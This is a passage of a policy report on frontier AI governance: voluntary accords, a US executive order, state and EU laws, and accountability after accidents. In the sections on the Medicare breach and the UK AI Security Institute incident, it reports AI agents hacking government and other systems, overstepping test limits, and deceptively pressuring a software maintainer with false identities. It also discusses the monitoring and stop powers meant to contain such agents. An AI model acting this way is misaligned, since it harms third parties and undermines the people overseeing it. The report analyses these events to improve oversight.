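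The accord has no penalties. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies can also apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them either way. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

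Some signatories would have to change much more than others. Anthropic's framework already committed it to third-party audits, and OpenAI already had a board committee overseeing safety decisions. In July the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It had also urged Meta to set up a way to audit its framework, and could not tell who at Google DeepMind was able to halt a release without the executives' agreement. A working safety team at xAI would therefore be much better evidence of the accord's influence than a new audit contract at Anthropic.

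### Deadlines with few definitions

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House statement that followed. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, all still voluntary.

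| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains undefined in public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can stop a training run |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor can see, and when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the company may take |
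| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict they must be, and whether the public will see them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Who counts as independent, and what follows if the committee finds a breach |

A company would meet the auditor deadline whether it hired a consultant for a two-week review that relies mostly on what managers say or gave METR months of access to its training records. It would also meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor never finished the work.

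The dates are also in an awkward order. Companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check. The board committee may meet on the day those standards are due, when it would have little to review, and companies only "aim" to hold that meeting.

The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, is the nearest thing the accord has to a monitor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. When the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, it started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and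 the control of models.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is building a system through which companies would warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "inadequate corrective action". However, they did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, and their warning did not specify what would happen to a company that reports late.

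### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, almost four months before the accord. The order is legally binding, but only on federal agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text published in the Federal Register, told them to strengthen the defences of federal computer systems and set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. It also gave them until 1 August to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary scheme for early access.

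A developer that takes part goes through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, on the basis of the classified test.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
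4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order also directs federal prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. These prosecutions rely on existing criminal laws, which generally require intent and so would not easily apply to a developer whose agent escaped from a test by accident.

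Developers accepted the scheme at a White House meeting on 4 August. The government did not publish it, but Nolan (2026) reported some of its contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The scheme reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but one source said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Models with downloadable weights appear to be left out. During the review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model, which could reduce the danger from internal use, at least for a month.

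The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. If the classified test missed an important ability, no outside expert would be able to notice. The federation suggests using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. The change would be fairly modest, because the agencies would still make the final decision.

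The order and the accord have no formal connection. A company can sign the accord without giving the government a model, and it can submit models for review without hiring an auditor. The order is mostly about what a model could do to other people's computers, while the accord is about whether a company controls its own models. They do share some officials, including Cairncross, who advises on the classified test and helps run the accord's working group.

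The order may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. But it also notes that the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how this might affect companies' compliance. A developer that has watched this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a request. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

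That kind of pressure can get a model into a government laboratory, but it is a poor way to make companies adopt particular safeguards. A company can't tell which precautions would protect it from a sudden export restriction. It may conclude that staying on good terms with the White House matters more than improving its safeguards.

### Three sets of binding rules

California, New York and the European Union have set out what they want from developers. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

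| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25, for the strictest duties |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, reports on new models | Safety framework, reports on new models | Summary of training data, and some safety summaries under the code |
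| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

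California's SB 53 makes parts of a company's voluntary framework enforceable. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish a framework and follow it. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It also has to regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

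The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies ways to check them. California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials will sort through incident reports. The checking is the weaker half for now, because the law does not require an independent audit. The voluntary accord goes further than the law on this point. Few people have the expertise to help. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined California's emergency services office, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, now works at OpenAI.

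New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident in which a model helps kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must register with a new state office by 1 January 2027. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out.

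Secrecy may encourage companies to report more fully, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the state responds. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) proposes sharing the reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would let more officials look for patterns without making the reports public.

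New York is still hiring staff for AI oversight. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

The European Union requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

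The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies that follow its safety chapter send the Commission a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must publish summaries only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that refuses still has duties under the Act, but it must show in some other way that it complies and may face more questions.

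The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026. That is little time to complete a complex investigation, so the absence of a large fine would not yet indicate how strict the Commission intends to be.

### What a fine can achieve

The American fines are large enough to make a company publish a document, since writing one costs much less than $1 million, but too small to make it delay an important model. For example, if a delay would cost a developer $100 million, the developer would save $97 million by releasing the model on time, even if New York were certain to fine it $3 million.

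The maximum European fine could affect that decision. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the 3 per cent maximum is €600 million. A one-in-five chance of the full fine would cost it €120 million on average, more than a €100 million delay. The Commission might well impose a smaller fine, and the developer might think it could win in court, but the threat is still far stronger than any in the state laws.

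A company that breaks the law by ignoring its own safety framework risks more than a fine. An official finding against it could frighten customers and help people who sue it. For a company trying to sell shares to the public, that might matter more than the fine.

### California tests its powers

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The group could make this complaint because SB 53 had made the company's framework legally binding, whereas no court could have heard a complaint about the Seoul commitments.

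The break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test, and the law did badly. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. SB 53 defines critical safety incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage, and the break-in hurt nobody. New York's wording is similar. The European code is broader and includes serious cybersecurity breaches. But the EU's AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

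Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's stricter predecessor to SB 53, in 2024. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers then dropped some safety and liability provisions from SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The bill passed partly because companies could accept the weakened version.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the break-in anyway. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued, accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*,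 2026). According to Scripps News, he also alleges the company made deceptive claims about safety (*California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than SB 53, and California counties have used it against makers of lead paint. The lawsuit against OpenAI is therefore better evidence that general law can apply to AI developers than that SB 53 works. OpenAI has not had a chance to answer the allegations at trial, and a court may reject them.

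Other states also pressured OpenAI, even without a frontier law. The Iowa Attorney General's Office led 15 states in demanding an explanation of the break-in. OpenAI then asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company may have learned from the accident, or wanted a say in rules it expected anyway. A large company can also afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller competitor.

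This legal attention makes OpenAI's training pauses harder to interpret. Bonta announced his investigation in August, the same month OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt to some training, and a company facing an investigation has good reason to look careful. But OpenAI itself gives technical reasons for the pauses, and the break-in would have justified much of the caution even if nobody had threatened to sue.

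### Will the state laws last?

A company has less reason to make expensive changes for a state law if it expects the federal government to override that law soon. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a proposal to do so through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The following month, Trump signed an executive order favouring a single national policy, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order.

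The effort continued in the courts and in Congress. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Because that law deals with discrimination, a ruling on it would not directly settle whether California can regulate catastrophic risks. A draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden certain state AI laws.

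Despite this, New York opened its register on 10 November. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic will have to register. Developers that hoped for a federal override before the state laws began did not get one in time in California, and had only weeks left in New York.

### Did legal deadlines improve the frameworks?

The Future of Life Institute observed in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The companies were preparing for laws that already existed, so any effect on their frameworks was mostly ordinary legal compliance. This isn't quite the shadow of hierarchy, in which companies regulate themselves to head off new laws.

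The contents of the updates are better evidence than their timing. Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. SB 53 requires frameworks to address the risks of internal use, and the European code lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among its main risks. Meta also added provisions on loss of control. If companies had updated their frameworks only because they had new research to report, so many matches with the legal texts would be something of a coincidence. But the frameworks could also have shaped the rules, since the drafters read them and consulted many of the same experts as the companies.

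Comparing these companies with other developers also suggests that law has an effect. Mistral and Z.ai made the same promise in Seoul to publish a framework, but the institute found that neither had published a full one by mid-2026. The five companies with fuller frameworks are all American, and California can easily enforce its laws against them. They are also richer and under more scrutiny, so law is only one of several differences.

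The European code requires a company to send its framework to the Commission, while California requires it to publish one. Mistral, a French company, could have satisfied the Commission without the public seeing anything, so its example does not necessarily show that European law has had little effect.

Other causes are possible. AI models became much more capable in early 2026, especially at hacking, so a framework written for weaker models would have needed changes anyway. Companies also read each other's policies. The summer's accidents cannot be a cause, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face became public.

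Law seems to have affected what the frameworks cover more than how strict they are. The institute's reviewers still found some frameworks without numerical thresholds, clear decision-makers or genuinely independent audits. None of the three sets of rules requires a company to stop at a risk level set by the government, so a company can comply by describing at length how it will use its judgement.

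Making promises enforceable may even discourage companies from making demanding ones. If a developer promised to pause when its model passed a certain test and then broke that promise, California could now fine it under SB 53, whereas before the law it would have faced embarrassment. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to replace "we will pause" with "we will consider appropriate measures", which the law would allow as long as the company published its reasons.

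In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. It blamed competition rather than legal risk, and there is no evidence that its lawyers prompted the change. But other companies weakened similar promises around the same time, so legislators should take the incentive to promise less seriously. Writing a minimum requirement into the law would remedy this, because a company couldn't escape it by promising less.

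### Can a promise prevent a law?

A voluntary pact can also protect companies from legislation. If legislators believe the accord is working, they may see less need for a law, and the companies will have avoided fines by promising to form teams and hire auditors. The administration prefers this route. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day the companies signed the accord, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them.

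The administration has said it doesn't want a law and has asked companies to police themselves. According to the theory of the shadow of hierarchy, this weakens the accord because the administration gives up much of its power to threaten companies with legislation. It can still bargain with export controls and government contracts, but it has not tied either to the accord's deadlines.

The history of safety frameworks suggests the opposite. They began as one company's policy in 2023 and became a joint promise at Seoul in 2024. California made them compulsory for large developers the next year. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* shows that the bill's new disclosure rules drew on advice from a working group of AI experts. Lawmakers can more easily require something that companies already do, because the companies can't plausibly argue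 that it is impossible. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

OpenAI has made a similar case for building on existing promises. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which it published in June 2026, lists companies' voluntary commitments and their work with the federal testing centre among the building blocks of a future system. The blueprint came out in the same week as the executive order and the Obernolte–Trahan draft (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The law firm Skadden likewise thought the order's voluntary scheme could become a foundation for more substantial oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

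On balance, voluntary promises seem to make weak laws easier to pass and strong laws harder. SB 53 mostly required large developers to keep doing what the leading ones had already promised, and the stricter proposals were dropped. If Congress copied the accord into law, every large developer would need an auditor, including Microsoft and Amazon. That would be real progress, but Congress would still have to decide who counts as an auditor and whether anyone has to act on the auditor's findings.

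### What the new Congress may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. This makes federal legislation more likely, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Trahan, who will be in the majority, co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act. It would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian agency, where she argues that people can see and question that oversight. Congress could also require testing before release, an option the Congressional Research Service raised in July.

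Any federal bill is likely to reopen the argument about overriding state laws, because companies would rather follow one set of rules than several. A federal law that overrode the states might be a net gain for safety if it required audits and gave an agency the power to stop dangerous releases. If it only required companies to publish frameworks, it would take away California's and New York's powers and give the public little in return.

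Congressional committees can act sooner than Congress can pass a law. They can demand documents, including the testing scheme that the White House has kept private since August, and call executives to testify. In February, once the accord's deadlines have passed, a committee could ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, what the auditor was allowed to see and what it found. The accord does not require the companies to make any of this public.

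## Who answers when something goes wrong?

An accountability forum is a body to which an actor must explain itself, and which can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences. A congressional committee that made AI companies explain their audits would be acting as one. Frontier AI has few such forums, and two accidents in the summer of 2026 tested them. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. In July, models that the British AI Security Institute was testing acted against real people, so the institute had to account for its own mistakes.

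### What accountability requires

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave the standard definition of accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies may have to explain the operation to a medical board, which can question her, decide whether she was at fault and take away her licence.

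By this definition, accountability requires more than openness. A company that publishes a frank account of an accident has explained itself, but readers can't make it answer follow-up questions, and they can't do much if the answers are poor.

It can also be hard to say who the actor is. In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to a decision and nobody may seem responsible for it, even if the result is plainly bad. Bovens discusses four ways a forum can assign responsibility. It can hold the organisation responsible as a whole, or its leader, or every member equally, or each person for their own part. Blaming the organisation is simple but may mean that nobody inside it faces consequences. Judging each person's part is fairer but requires detailed records of who did what. In frontier AI the people involved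 are often spread across several organisations, which makes all four approaches harder.

Yannis Papadopoulos, a political scientist at the University of Lausanne, argued in 2007 that governing through networks weakens democratic accountability in particular. His reasons fit frontier AI well:

- Outsiders can't easily see what a network decides. Washington's scheme for testing models, for instance, is still secret.
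- Elected representatives play little part. President Trump and six companies agreed the White House accord without a vote in Congress.
- Several levels of government share the decisions, so each can point to another.
- Members answer mainly to their peers, who understand the work better than voters do but also need each other's goodwill.

### The Medicare breach

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government health body, it broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and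 text messages.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach | Days since it happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team | 54 |
| 10 September | Services Australia, in an email that nobody read that day | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
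| 24 September | The public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. After its security team had documented the breach, the company took at least 29 more days to tell Services Australia. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". OpenAI offered a briefing and evidence, and said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

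OpenAI may have told Services Australia without a clear legal duty to tell anyone. Australia's scheme for reporting data breaches covers personal information, which OpenAI believed the agent had not touched. California's reporting law probably didn't apply either, since nobody was hurt.

The Australian government was also slow to tell itself. Its own AI Safety Institute heard about the accident nine days after OpenAI's email.

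Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was the most prominent critic. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. It also reports that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and that at that stage nobody was believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

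In Parliament, Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and the minister for government services released it on 23 November. It showed when each official had learned of the breach, and that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. The request revealed much more about the government than about OpenAI, whose deliberations between 12 August and 10 September remain private.

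The breach led to a taskforce, a rapid review by government agencies, and a stronger case for the AI safety law that the government wants to introduce in 2027, but none of these is a penalty for OpenAI.

Services Australia was in a weak position to complain about slowness because it had often been slow to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* covers an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. It reported 117 of them 50 or more days after becoming aware of the breach. OpenAI's 29 days was shorter, but OpenAI was telling the owner of a vulnerable system rather than a regulator, and the owner can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about.

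In OpenAI's defence, Services Australia started investigating only after the company's email, so without OpenAI's own search the breach might never have come out. A government that punishes a company for reporting an accident gives other companies a reason not to look for theirs. It would be better to punish delay, for example by setting a deadline of a few days after staff confirm a break-in and treating companies that meet it leniently. Companies might then be slow to confirm anything, so the regulator would also need to see when the first warning signs appeared.

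### A tester's own accident

The British accident began with a routine test of hacking skills on simulated computer networks. On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations over the previous three days. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

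The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, staff counted 19 actions outside the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

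More than one organisation contributed to what went wrong. Anthropic had trained the model that misbehaved most. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had also set some tasks up wrongly, so they seemed to have no permitted solution, and had not designed its monitoring to work in real time. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved.

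The software developer Simon Willison was surprised by the lack of network restrictions and called the agents' attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. But the set-up can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

The institute told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before it told the public in August. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. The institute also contacted others who were affected.

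Most of the judging happened inside the institute, which both set the conditions for restarting its tests and decided that it had met them. It investigated itself, paused its riskiest cyber tests and required three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October, the institute announced that it had made these changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing.

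The institute also planned an independent review by METR, but was still settling the scope when it published its report. METR has the skills to do the review, and its criticism could embarrass the institute. But this would be the kind of peer accountability that worried Papadopoulos, because METR works in the same small field, uses the institute's software and can't impose consequences.

In October the institute published a study of the models' behaviour, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which notes that Anthropic had carried out a separate analysis. Having a second analysis helps, but both came from organisations that had contributed to the accident, so neither organisation was well placed to weigh its own share of the blame against the other's.

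A minister answers to Parliament for what the institute does, so MPs could ask who approved the internet access and whether anybody had objected. Whether they get a useful answer depends on how much they understand and how long they stay interested.

Even a willing actor may struggle to explain an accident like this. The institute could not say for certain when, if ever, the main agent had distinguished the real world from a fictional test. The people who connect an agent to the internet can explain that decision, but may be unable to explain what the agent then did. A forum would therefore do better to focus on their precautions.

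### Companies judge themselves, and few people judge the testers

Tony Rost, of the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, compares six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). He condenses Bovens's definition of accountability into information, debate and judgement, and asks whether each arrangement has all three, with an independent forum and a record of enforcement.

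| Arrangement | Rost's rating for accountability |
| --- | --- |
| US regulation of medical devices that use AI | Strong |
| International nuclear inspections, as a possible model for AI | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained |
| Risk-scoring software in US criminal sentencing | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing |

The companies get the worst rating because they judge themselves, and no outside body can make them justify the decisions they make under voluntary commitments. Similarly, after the Medicare breach, OpenAI decided how serious the breach was, whom to tell and when.

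Rost made the ratings alone and offers the patterns he found as hypotheses. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He wrote before California sued OpenAI, and a court can impose consequences. His rating for the EU AI Act reflects that only three of 27 member states had both required authorities in place by early 2025. That shortfall matters less for frontier models, which the European Commission supervises directly.

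He rates the British institute "adequate" mainly because of its published work and Parliament's scrutiny. He had already noticed that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses to share a model. The July accident exposed a second gap, since the institute could choose its own reviewer and decide on its own when to restart.

Private evaluators have even fewer people to answer to. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI models' hacking skills, had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The model being tested broke into a real website, apparently because it treated the site as part of the simulation. Irregular paused the tests, began an audit and made sure the affected parties heard about it. It found no impact beyond the site's own data.

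This was a responsible reaction, but a careless evaluator could have done much less. AI evaluators generally don't need a licence that a regulator could revoke. A client can drop them, though a client that mainly wants good results may not mind a few mistakes. Companies rarely reply in public to evaluators' most serious findings, and evaluators have few duties to answer for their own errors.

Licensing would help. Ball proposes it for private regulators, as do Hadfield and Clark. An easier first step would be to require every institute and evaluator to report accidents to a body that it didn't choose. The same body could approve restarting dangerous tests. This might slow urgent work, but the British institute's riskiest tests stopped for weeks anyway.

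### Nobody's job to coordinate

An accident can involve a developer, a tester, a cloud provider and several governments. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' policies cover prevention at length but include little on how different organisations should respond together when it fails. These organisations have no shared vocabulary for failures that cross from one field to another and no agreed way to raise the alarm, and they don't know how the others will react.

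The Medicare correspondence illustrates all three. OpenAI reported a vulnerability, while the prime minister spoke of a hack. The news reached national officials through an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the officials then had to guess what OpenAI would publish.

Mengesha thinks organisations neglect this work for economic reasons. Everyone benefits if a developer keeps an emergency team ready, but the developer pays for it. A detailed plan also limits a company's freedom to bargain later. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments based on climate change, groups of players could avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough money to a common fund. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

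Other fields have dealt with parts of the problem. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear authorities rate accidents on a shared scale, so they don't have to argue about terms during an emergency.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI, which would work like this:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes scenarios of things that might go wrong.
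2. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan. It lists what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, duplication and conflicts.
4. The participants practise, and the panel revises the scenarios after drills and real accidents.

The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or a better chance at government contracts. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met.

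Suppose one scenario had been a developer discovering an old break-in by its agent at a foreign government agency. OpenAI might have filed a plan to email the agency's public inbox, while Australia's plan might have named a national office staffed around the clock. The authority would have noticed the mismatch before anything happened. This could have saved most of the nine days in Canberra and, if OpenAI's plan had included a deadline, much of the 29 days before them. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, because a response plan only starts when somebody notices a problem.

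Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail in several ways. The panel might choose scenarios that are too narrow to be useful or too broad to prepare for. Organisations might trust plans that nobody has practised, or file plans they can't or won't carry out. Companies could gain influence over the panel and keep uncomfortable scenarios off the list. The bond would discourage empty plans, but somebody needs the authority to hold the money and decide when a company has failed, or the registry could become another tool that exists in name only.

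Mengesha replies that some coordination now is better than perfect coordination later. A minimal registry needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, and it could start in one country or between two. This argument is more convincing for a registry than for most voluntary schemes. A company gives up very little by promising to phone the right office within two days, whereas it could lose its lead over competitors if it promised to pause training.

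### A name, a supervisor and two clocks

A registry covers the response to an accident, but someone also has to answer for the decision that came before it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) starts with the people inside an organisation who could have stopped that decision, and proposes three measures.

- **A named person on every consequential decision.** Before anyone acts, the organisation records who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the decision could still be undone. A supervisor sees the full record and the public sees a summary.
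- **A supervisor who can stop things.** An independent team inside the company would have an employee's access and money from a fund shared between companies. It could halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a very capable model or letting agents work outside a sandbox.
- **Two published clocks.** One measures how long a model took to build. The other measures how long an independent team took to complete a review that it had defined in advance. The company also states which checks must be finished before its next major step.

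The named record directly addresses the problem of many hands. At the British institute, it would show who had approved open internet access and whether anyone had warned that newer models made it riskier. But naming people also gives an organisation an easy scapegoat, and it may make them too cautious. A surgeon can keep her patients' death rate low by refusing very sick patients. An evaluator whose name is on every dangerous test might likewise stop running the tests that reveal the most. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge how well people made the decision, not how it turned out. That is sensible, though reviewers would find it hard to do after a disaster.

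The supervisor would have more power than companies currently promise outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving evaluators permanent access like an employee's, but not the power to stop anything. A contract could give them that power, but the company might define the triggers for a stop so narrowly that they never applied, or leave the agreement just when a stop would be most expensive. To protect companies that go first, Rosenbacke and colleagues would delay the stopping power until enough competitors had signed, which could take a long time.

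Even a supervisor with strong legal powers may not use them in time. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The clocks address a real problem. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, before the break-in at Hugging Face, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. However, comparing building time with reviewing time would not directly reveal that delay. For accidents, publishing how long an organisation took to notice, and then how long it took to tell the people affected, would be more useful. For the Medicare breach, those figures would be up to 54 days and at least 29 days.

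Any company could publish its names and time limits next week without anyone else's agreement, but Rosenbacke and colleagues expect many answers to be "fluent, plausible and impossible to check". They would accept only answers that give a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has. This is a good way to expose tools that exist only in name, but there is no independent body to apply it yet. Three of the four authors disclose an interest, since they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

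### People and developers outside the network

The maintainer who turned down the harmful code had never agreed to take part in a British government test. Australians had no say in how OpenAI supervised an agent that could reach their government's websites. The Seoul commitments don't require companies to involve the public. Rost gives voluntary commitments a failing rating on whether affected people can challenge a decision. He also cites complaints that industry had better access than civil society to the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

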